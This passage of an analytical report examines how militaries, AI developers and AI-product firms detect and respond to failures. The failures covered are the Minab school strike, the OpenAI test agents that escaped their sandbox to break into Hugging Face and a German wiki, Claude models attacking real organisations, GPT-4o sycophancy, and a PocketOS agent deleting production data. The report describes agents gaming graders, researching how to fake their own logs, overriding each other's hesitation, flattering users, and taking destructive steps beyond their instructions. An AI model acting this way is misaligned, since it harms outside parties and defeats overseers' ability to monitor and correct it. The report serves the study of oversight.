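An Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 illustrates the second. A Patriot battery failed to intercept it because the software's timing lost precision when the system ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for that long. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because people understood the cause, and that a better culture in the unit could not have prevented it.

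Four longer cases support the theory. Three are accidents: the Vincennes shootdown, the 2003 Patriot incidents and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed 10 sailors. Ding traces the software's role in them to the requirements stage and to weak ties between developers and operators. The navy first blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. In the fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the military successfully used software from a program called Kessel Run, whose developers worked in short cycles and could revise the software as users' needs changed.

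Three accidents and one success can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it causes accidents. Plenty of software from the same process has presumably worked. Ding's theory alone also can't explain why the army and the navy gave their systems different amounts of trust. The explanations complement each other fairly well, though, because developers largely determine which errors reach an operator and how visible they are, while doctrine and training affect what the operator does next.

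Language models built for general use are not designed around a targeting officer's work. Ding thinks commercial firms may do better than traditional contractors because they are used to revising software in response to users, but he warns that adapting an off-the-shelf product to feedback from military operations may cost too much. Classified use makes adaptation harder still, because a supplier that can't see how its model fails has little information to guide revisions.

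### The school at Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school had just told parents that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, relays a Red Crescent doctor's account that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that room.

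Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same totals. In April the local prosecutor lowered an earlier Iranian figure of 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. Twenty-five US senators put the toll at 175 or more in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Iranian state media reported the highest total, 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The lower figures look more reliable because they are based on identified individuals.

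The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). A preliminary American inquiry had also found that US forces were likely responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its full investigation.

The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site. Images from three years later show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes. The military's targeting records never caught up. Leaks from the investigation and other press reports describe five chances to correct them:

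- In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school. The note went into a digital tool with no connection to the official targeting database.
- Staff reviewed the site several more times, and nobody updated the database.
- Before the strike, the military's systems displayed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
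- Commanders could have requested an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. It is unclear whether anyone did.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes reporting that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors criticized the system in 2020. This resembles Ding's third mechanism, a known fault that stays in place. The targeting workforce had also shrunk. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. An institution can have excellent training in general and still neglect the one specialty that a new system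 depends on.

The loss of the specialists was more recent. The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that the Pentagon eliminated these positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, while Michigan Public (2026) describes the office that Congress created for this work as dramatically scaled back. By both accounts, fewer people were responsible for checking whether a target was a school.

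At Minab, different people met different conditions for effective oversight. The analyst saw and understood the change seven years before the strike but apparently could not correct the official record. The commanders could have removed the site from the list but reportedly chose not to wait for newer intelligence. Short decision times, the first premise of the argument about confident errors, explain only what happened in the last hours, because the target was a fixed building that the military had years to check.

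### What Maven and Claude did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It can propose targets, match them with weapons and units, and assess the damage afterwards. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

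Accounts of Claude's part in this conflict differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, the most detailed account of how the parts fit together, describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate other parts of the system and does not recommend targets directly. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which ran the campaign.) The article also notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment existed before any large language model. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says Claude scanned and summarized documents. None of these accounts shows that Claude selected the school.

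Whether Maven contributed is a separate dispute. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list over decades, and argued that software could have prevented the strike, since even an internet search showed a school there. Bloomberg's September investigation, summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), gave Maven a larger role. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had taken the outdated label from military records and recommended the site for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or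 carried out the attack, and retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the origin of the error is separated from the failure to catch it. On every account, the false belief that the building was military began with people and an old database. It is much less certain whether AI made people less likely to catch the error. Bloomberg's sources suggest that it did, and speed is a plausible reason. For example, 40 reviewers working 12 hours each could spend almost five hours on each of 100 targets. If software produced 1,000 targets in the same time without speeding up verification, they would have only 29 minutes for each. Defense One concludes that in Iran, Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them.

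On the other hand, the military might well have struck the school without Maven. The site was on an old list of fixed targets, and American forces have made similar mistakes without such a system. Crootof notes that experts attributed half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. A firmer answer would require the investigation's records of who reviewed the site, how long they spent on it and what was on their screens.

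No public evidence shows misalignment at Minab. Maven appears to have passed on a wrong label, as a records agent would if a clerk had marked live accounts as closed. Automation bias does not fully explain the strike either. If the reports are right, officials accepted a recommendation and bypassed warnings about the data behind it, which resembles the selective attention on the Vincennes. The case is therefore evidence about oversight capacity, because a military that acts on a wrong record despite warnings would probably do no better against a misaligned system that gave none.

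The wider campaign comes closer to a misspecified objective. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with victory. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. If Feldstein is right, the software worked as its users intended, but they used it to pursue the wrong goal. It is easier to count the targets struck each day than to measure progress toward ending a war, so an institution under pressure to show results has a reason to keep using the wrong measure.

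### How the military handled the feedback

Information about the Minab strike arrived quickly, although the fourth premise holds that a military gets little feedback from the people it harms. Journalists and satellite images documented the strike, and one source told CNN that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. The institution failed afterwards, in how it used that information.

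US forces normally assess a strike in up to three stages. The first two, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts examine all available intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the mission. Cohen reports that commanders had not ordered this stage by early July, and his sources called the omission unprecedented for a notable strike. Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official said instead that the Pentagon meant its independent investigation to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. Investigators submitted their findings in April, and the official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years.

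Cohen's sources linked the caution to a 2025 Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which contradicted President Trump by finding that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. After the finding became public, Hegseth and the White House were furious with the agency's leaders, and its director later lost his job. The military can have good reasons for secrecy, but the sources describe officials using it to avoid embarrassment.

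The best available evidence for the argument about sycophancy concerns people. Analysts who see a director lose his job after an unwelcome report have a reason to soften their own. If such an institution judges AI assistants by how satisfied senior officers are with them, it could end up choosing a sycophantic one, and the analysts best placed to notice would have reason to keep quiet. Nobody has shown this happening with a military AI system.

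Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

### Language models in simulated crises

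Simulations let researchers study more consequential decisions without waiting for a real crisis. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models showed sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises. However, a model that reasons well about strategy can still give dangerous advice. Crootof lists a bias toward escalation in war games among the known weaknesses of large language models.

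For an army, the practical risk is more that a tired staff officer asks a model for options and receives a list that leans toward force than that a model gets control of nuclear weapons. A confident, well-argued list would be hard to challenge in the time available. If the officer already favored a strike, a sycophantic model could tilt the list even further toward force.

Such games are not reliable forecasts. A simulated leader faces no voters, allies or personal danger, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction. A game can also give a model the whole decision, while the American targeting process divides it among intelligence staff, weapons specialists, lawyers, planners and a commander. Earlier research found that language models and human experts behaved differently in war games, so a model's choices may not predict what officers would do.

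Simulations are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting wars. A defense ministry could give a model the same crisis with and without a deadline, or with and without a commander's stated preference, and see whether its advice changes. If the commander's preference changes the advice, staff should ask the model for options before telling it what the commander wants. The experiments on simulated workplaces suggest that deadlines, at least, could have a large effect.

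### Whether the supplier or the deployer sets the limits

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over who decides what a military may do with a model. Anthropic kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI.

The case for letting the supplier set limits starts with the supplier's knowledge of the model. Crootof finds Anthropic's warning about Claude's unreliability credible because contractors normally have an incentive to praise their products, and she compares it to a manufacturer reporting that its equipment is unfit for a purpose. A company that markets itself as careful might also gain from such a warning, but the technical judgment could still be right.

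The case for giving the deployer control starts with a government's responsibility to voters and courts for how it fights. The government also knows the mission and the enemy. Few people would want a private company to be able to veto a country's defense policy or switch off a system in the middle of an operation. A supplier can't tell whether a military is keeping to the limits if it can't see how the military uses its model.

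Crootof agrees with Anthropic on the substance but thinks companies are a poor check on the military. US law largely protects military contractors from liability for defective products, and the Pentagon's response to Anthropic gives other suppliers a reason to stay silent. A military can also replace a supplier that objects with one that doesn't, so a limit one company sets lasts only as long as its competitors keep to it too.

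Limits of this kind are also weak because a contract that requires a human decision doesn't ensure that the person deciding has current images, enough time or a reason to heed a warning. Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons that act without human control, but Pentagon policy already required people to select every target, and by most accounts people approved the one at Minab.

The deployer is better placed to set those requirements. For example, it could require the targeting software to withhold any site whose imagery is older than a fixed limit until a named officer has confirmed what is there, and to record who overrode a warning and why. Lewis says that suppliers don't build features that prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them.

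## Companies that build and test frontier models

When a frontier developer tests its own model, the supplier and the deployer are the same company. Its staff can read the model's reasoning, retrain the model or shut it down, and nobody outside the company understands the model better. But the company runs each new model before anyone else has it, when little is known about how it tends to fail. It often tests with reduced safeguards, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if a filter blocks every attempt.

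According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rose by aggressively upgrading their chatbots while professing to work on keeping AI from becoming dangerous. Both aims can be sincere, but everyday decisions tend to favor speed, because the time lost by stopping a test is visible, while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. The company can usually absorb damage to its own servers. If an agent reaches outside systems, their owners, who never agreed to the test, may be less able to absorb the damage.

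These conditions should make overreach and specification gaming more likely, and also easier to discover afterwards:

1. Developers train and test agents by rewarding completed tasks, which rewards cheating whenever the cheating works.
2. They give some agents far more computing power than customers get, so an agent that is stuck can keep trying until it finds a way around the rules.
3. Pressure to move fast discourages staff from stopping a test over an ambiguous warning.
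4. Developers keep detailed logs and employ people who can interpret them, so someone who goes looking for a failure will probably find it.

A company like this could be good at discovering failures afterwards and still bad at catching them before they do harm.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so it ran the test without the filters its products use to block hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sealed environments with no internet access.

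OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

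The same technical report shows how many warnings OpenAI had.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the board |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
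| July 4–7 | Agents overloaded a shared server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, closed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on July 20 and went public the next day |

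The main attack ran from July 11 to 13, so OpenAI learned of its role about a week later. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

People at OpenAI saw the failure in May and again in June, and they apparently could have stopped the run on June 27, but they did not understand what they were seeing. One likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking, which would have been an emergency if it came from an accounting department, can look like a sign that the test is working.

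The response in early July had a similar weakness. Staff treated the takeover as a security fault and repaired the parts that had failed, but the agents were still looking for ways out. They reached the internet again on July 8, a day after the tests resumed.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI traces much of the behavior to its own training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. This supports the first premise, though the evidence comes from the company's own review of its logs.

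The test itself made things worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. These results support the second premise. A customer's agent would usually run out of budget before trying so many ways around an impossible task.

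METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The agents attacked because they were mistaken about how OpenAI was measuring them.

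In this way, specification gaming led to overreach and then to attempts at concealment. Many agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents ran small tests of a method for faking entries. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than the automated graders, so "scheming" describes the incident poorly, but a method for faking records would also deceive people.

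The agents also put pressure on each other. One recognized that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and continued. Others read the board and refused to take part. Researchers had to write the corrupt colleagues and urgent deadlines into the simulated workplaces, but here the agents supplied both.

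In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was evaluating its own products, and it described the experiments as preliminary in its technical report. But even if the effect were only a tenth as large, the company would have been testing its models under much more dangerous conditions than those its customers use.

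OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The system may do worse on unfamiliar failures, because OpenAI improved it with hindsight from this one. An alert also achieves little if the person who receives it decides that the test can continue, as happened on June 27.

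The third premise, about speed, has the weakest support. Neither OpenAI nor METR names competitive pressure as a cause. Resuming the tests two days after discovering the takeover is consistent with haste, but also with a belief that the repairs had worked. METR could not settle the question because the agreed scope of its review excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the causes in training and the quality of the company's investigation.

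### What OpenAI changed

By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards completed tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. These delays were expensive, and they show that a company will sometimes pause its work despite competition once a failure is public.

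OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or testing. It is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which gives an agent an acceptable option when its task is impossible.

The most important change may be that responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June 27, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. NASA had moved in the opposite direction before the Challenger disaster, when it began to expect engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe.

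The rule depends on monitors being able to detect trouble. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's own tests, in which the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior. OpenAI released Astra anyway in early September.

### Incidents that outsiders learned about late

The Hugging Face attack became public within days because the victim announced it. A related case stayed private for longer. Starting in May, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, as another message board. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter report that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, which they used to share ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting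 the pages in June, the agents made backups.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agents, and published its report on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day, but two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had known about it for weeks. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

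OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki case because it resembled ones the company had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company also promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. OpenAI's explanation has some merit, since a developer that reviews millions of test runs can't issue a press release for every agent that breaks a rule, and the industry had no agreed threshold for disclosure.

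But a company can tell the people affected without making a public announcement. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him, and DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Unlike the earlier cases, this one did not arise from a hacking test, so another developer that had checked only its cybersecurity tests would have missed something similar.

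In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is worrying even if the damage was small, because the government couldn't check what else the agent had reached until it knew about the breach.

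### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 led Anthropic to begin looking for similar failures on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic reached two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Office of Rep. Casar noted in a letter that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months.

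In its first explanation, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. By Anthropic's account, Claude attacked real organizations because it took them for part of the exercise.

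The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged because the newest of the three had behaved best.

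In September Anthropic revised this account after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to think it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model's good behavior also looked partly lucky, because it kept attacking in most of the replays.

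An agent that attacks a company because its instructions say the company is fictional has made a mistake, but if it has good evidence that the company is real and explains that evidence away, its behavior is much closer to an alignment failure. Anthropic acknowledged that its July description of the model's beliefs relied too heavily on the model's own statements.

The correction weakens the fourth premise. Anthropic found the incidents within a day of starting to look, but it needed weeks of experiments to learn that its first explanation was wrong. A firm that only rents the model could have read the model's stated reasons, but would have been much less able to test them. Even one of Anthropic's own new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

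The first search had also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This count of incidents excludes one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. The wider search is reassuring, but Claude may reason like the model it is reviewing and so accept the same excuses for its behavior.

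Anthropic has since set conditions for partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards, and it now tests models on a faulty exercise with no legitimate solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Retraining may have helped, but a developer that relied on it alone would still have a serious problem.

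### How much credit the companies deserve

Defenders of the companies can point out that the harm was limited. OpenAI's customers lost nothing, and the agents took only limited private data from Hugging Face. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued any goal beyond the exercises.

Other institutions also helped limit the damage. Hugging Face detected the attack and cut the agents off, and the public registry where Claude published its package automatically removed it after about an hour. OpenAI's agents had also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases and internal messaging, so agents with a different aim could have done far more damage. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and fears that it could be the last. That is a personal judgment, but a small loss in July is weak evidence about how much damage a more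 capable model would do with the same access.

The companies also published unusually detailed investigations. OpenAI gave the outside reviewers about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unredacted reasoning. The Pentagon has been much less open about the Minab strike. However, OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

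OpenAI also set the limits of the outside review. The reviewers spent six days on its premises, focused on one week of events and could not run the model mainly responsible. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

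The best argument in the companies' favor is that one disclosure led to another. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents that two of the victims had missed. Reliable organizations are supposed to respond to other organizations' accidents this way. But the speed of the search also shows that Anthropic already had the records and skills it needed. It had lacked a reason to look, and if disclosure gives competitors that reason, any incident a company keeps to itself can leave similar failures undiscovered elsewhere.

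### Outside assessors inside the companies

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent investigations in which outside experts can run the models involved and analyze their training data. Anthropic's September agreement with METR gave it wider access than OpenAI had given it, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend.

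The companies have since made more lasting arrangements. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

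An assessor already inside a company can notice a problem before the company decides it deserves an investigation. Someone with broad access in May might have connected the message board with the later alerts, which OpenAI's own teams failed to do. Unlike bank examiners, though, these assessors have no government authority and are there because the companies invited them.

Six assessors also can't read a meaningful share of 481 million transcripts, so they will have to rely on AI tools, possibly including the models they are assessing. Because METR works inside both companies, anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both. An assessor who finds a dangerous test in progress still needs someone at the company to stop it.

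## Companies that sell or use AI products

Most companies that use AI rent it and are less able than its developer to work out why it fails. They rely mainly on commercial pressure to expose failures, and how well that works depends on who bears the loss.

A firm that buys an agent for its own work bears most of the damage when the agent fails. It therefore tends to notice failures that interrupt work, such as the loss of next week's orders, and to miss slow damage, such as software that nobody on the staff understands any more. A firm that sells an AI product to the public leaves much of the harm with its customers, and learns of it only if they complain, leave or sue. This makes it likely to notice what customers dislike but miss harm to those who are pleased with the product. Many firms are in both positions, because they use agents to build something they sell.

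### How a satisfaction measure can produce sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered to the public through ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

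The company's account suggests the following mechanism:

1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the developer scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
2. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.
3. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal gave agreeable answers extra credit.
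4. The changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The weight given to user ratings can change which response scores higher. In a made-up example, a user asks about a poor business plan. Honest criticism scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while praise scores 0.7 and 0.9. Criticism scores higher overall (0.84 to 0.74) if ratings make up 20% of the total, but praise scores higher (0.80 to 0.75) if they make up 50%.

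The buttons were probably not the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including some to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Boeing had likewise approved each expansion of the 737 MAX's MCAS software separately. OpenAI's training rewarded sycophancy even though its published principles already discouraged it.

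OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behavior, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

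The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure, although it looks like the most realistic of these checks. It relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it shared the bias of the signal that had helped cause the problem. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces flattery, which then scores as an improvement in a test based on their ratings.

A small trial can also miss rare harm. If the update had given dangerous encouragement to one user in 100,000 each week, it would have affected 5,000 of 500 million users. A trial with 10,000 users would have had only about a 10% chance of including one of them.

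OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision wrong. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI recovered quickly, but the failure was easy to notice. A version half as flattering could have passed the same tests and drawn far fewer complaints. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so users would have had little reason to suspect a change.

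### Overtrust in Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Crashes involving Autopilot show how a seller's design can encourage customers to trust a system more than they should. Autopilot is an older kind of automation, and the crashes are not evidence of misalignment.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 Tesla crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people in total.

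NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention.

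NHTSA blamed Autopilot's weak checks on whether drivers were watching, combined with how easy the system was to use and how much it did. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering input and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. Other manufacturers' systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, because it suggests that they are not in control, while competitors used words like "assist".

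The crash counts don't establish whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because nobody had reliable figures for how often cars crashed while using it. Tesla mostly received crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. A seller can therefore collect a lot of data on uneventful miles and still miss many of its product's failures.

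In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot, about two million vehicles, to improve the warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

### Allegations and findings about Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI personas. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she argued for strict liability, under which a company can be liable even if it was not negligent.

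The case settled in January 2026, before a trial could test the claim. The defendants likely to settle this and similar cases included the company, two of its founders and Google, according to AEI, a think tank. Levine (2026) notes in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* that the first settlements were confidential and included no admission of liability, and that the claims in the remaining cases were unproven as of June. Families have made similar allegations against OpenAI, which denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the death of a 16-year-old user (Fortune, 2026).

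If the allegations are true, the failure resembled the one in the GPT-4o update but was more dangerous. A companion service benefits when people keep coming back, and a distressed teenager who chats for hours can appear to be very satisfied with it. But because of the settlement, no jury examined whether the company's measures rewarded such conversations.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* objected that the ban left the incentives behind the design unchanged, because some adults are vulnerable too. The age limit could also reduce the pressure to change the product for adults, because it removes the users courts and the public sympathize with most.

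### The PocketOS deletion

A failure that stops a business gets attention much faster. On April 24, 2026, the agent that PocketOS used was working in a test copy of the firm's systems when a credential failed. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the firm's account at Railway, its hosting company. Railway's system carried out the deletion at once.

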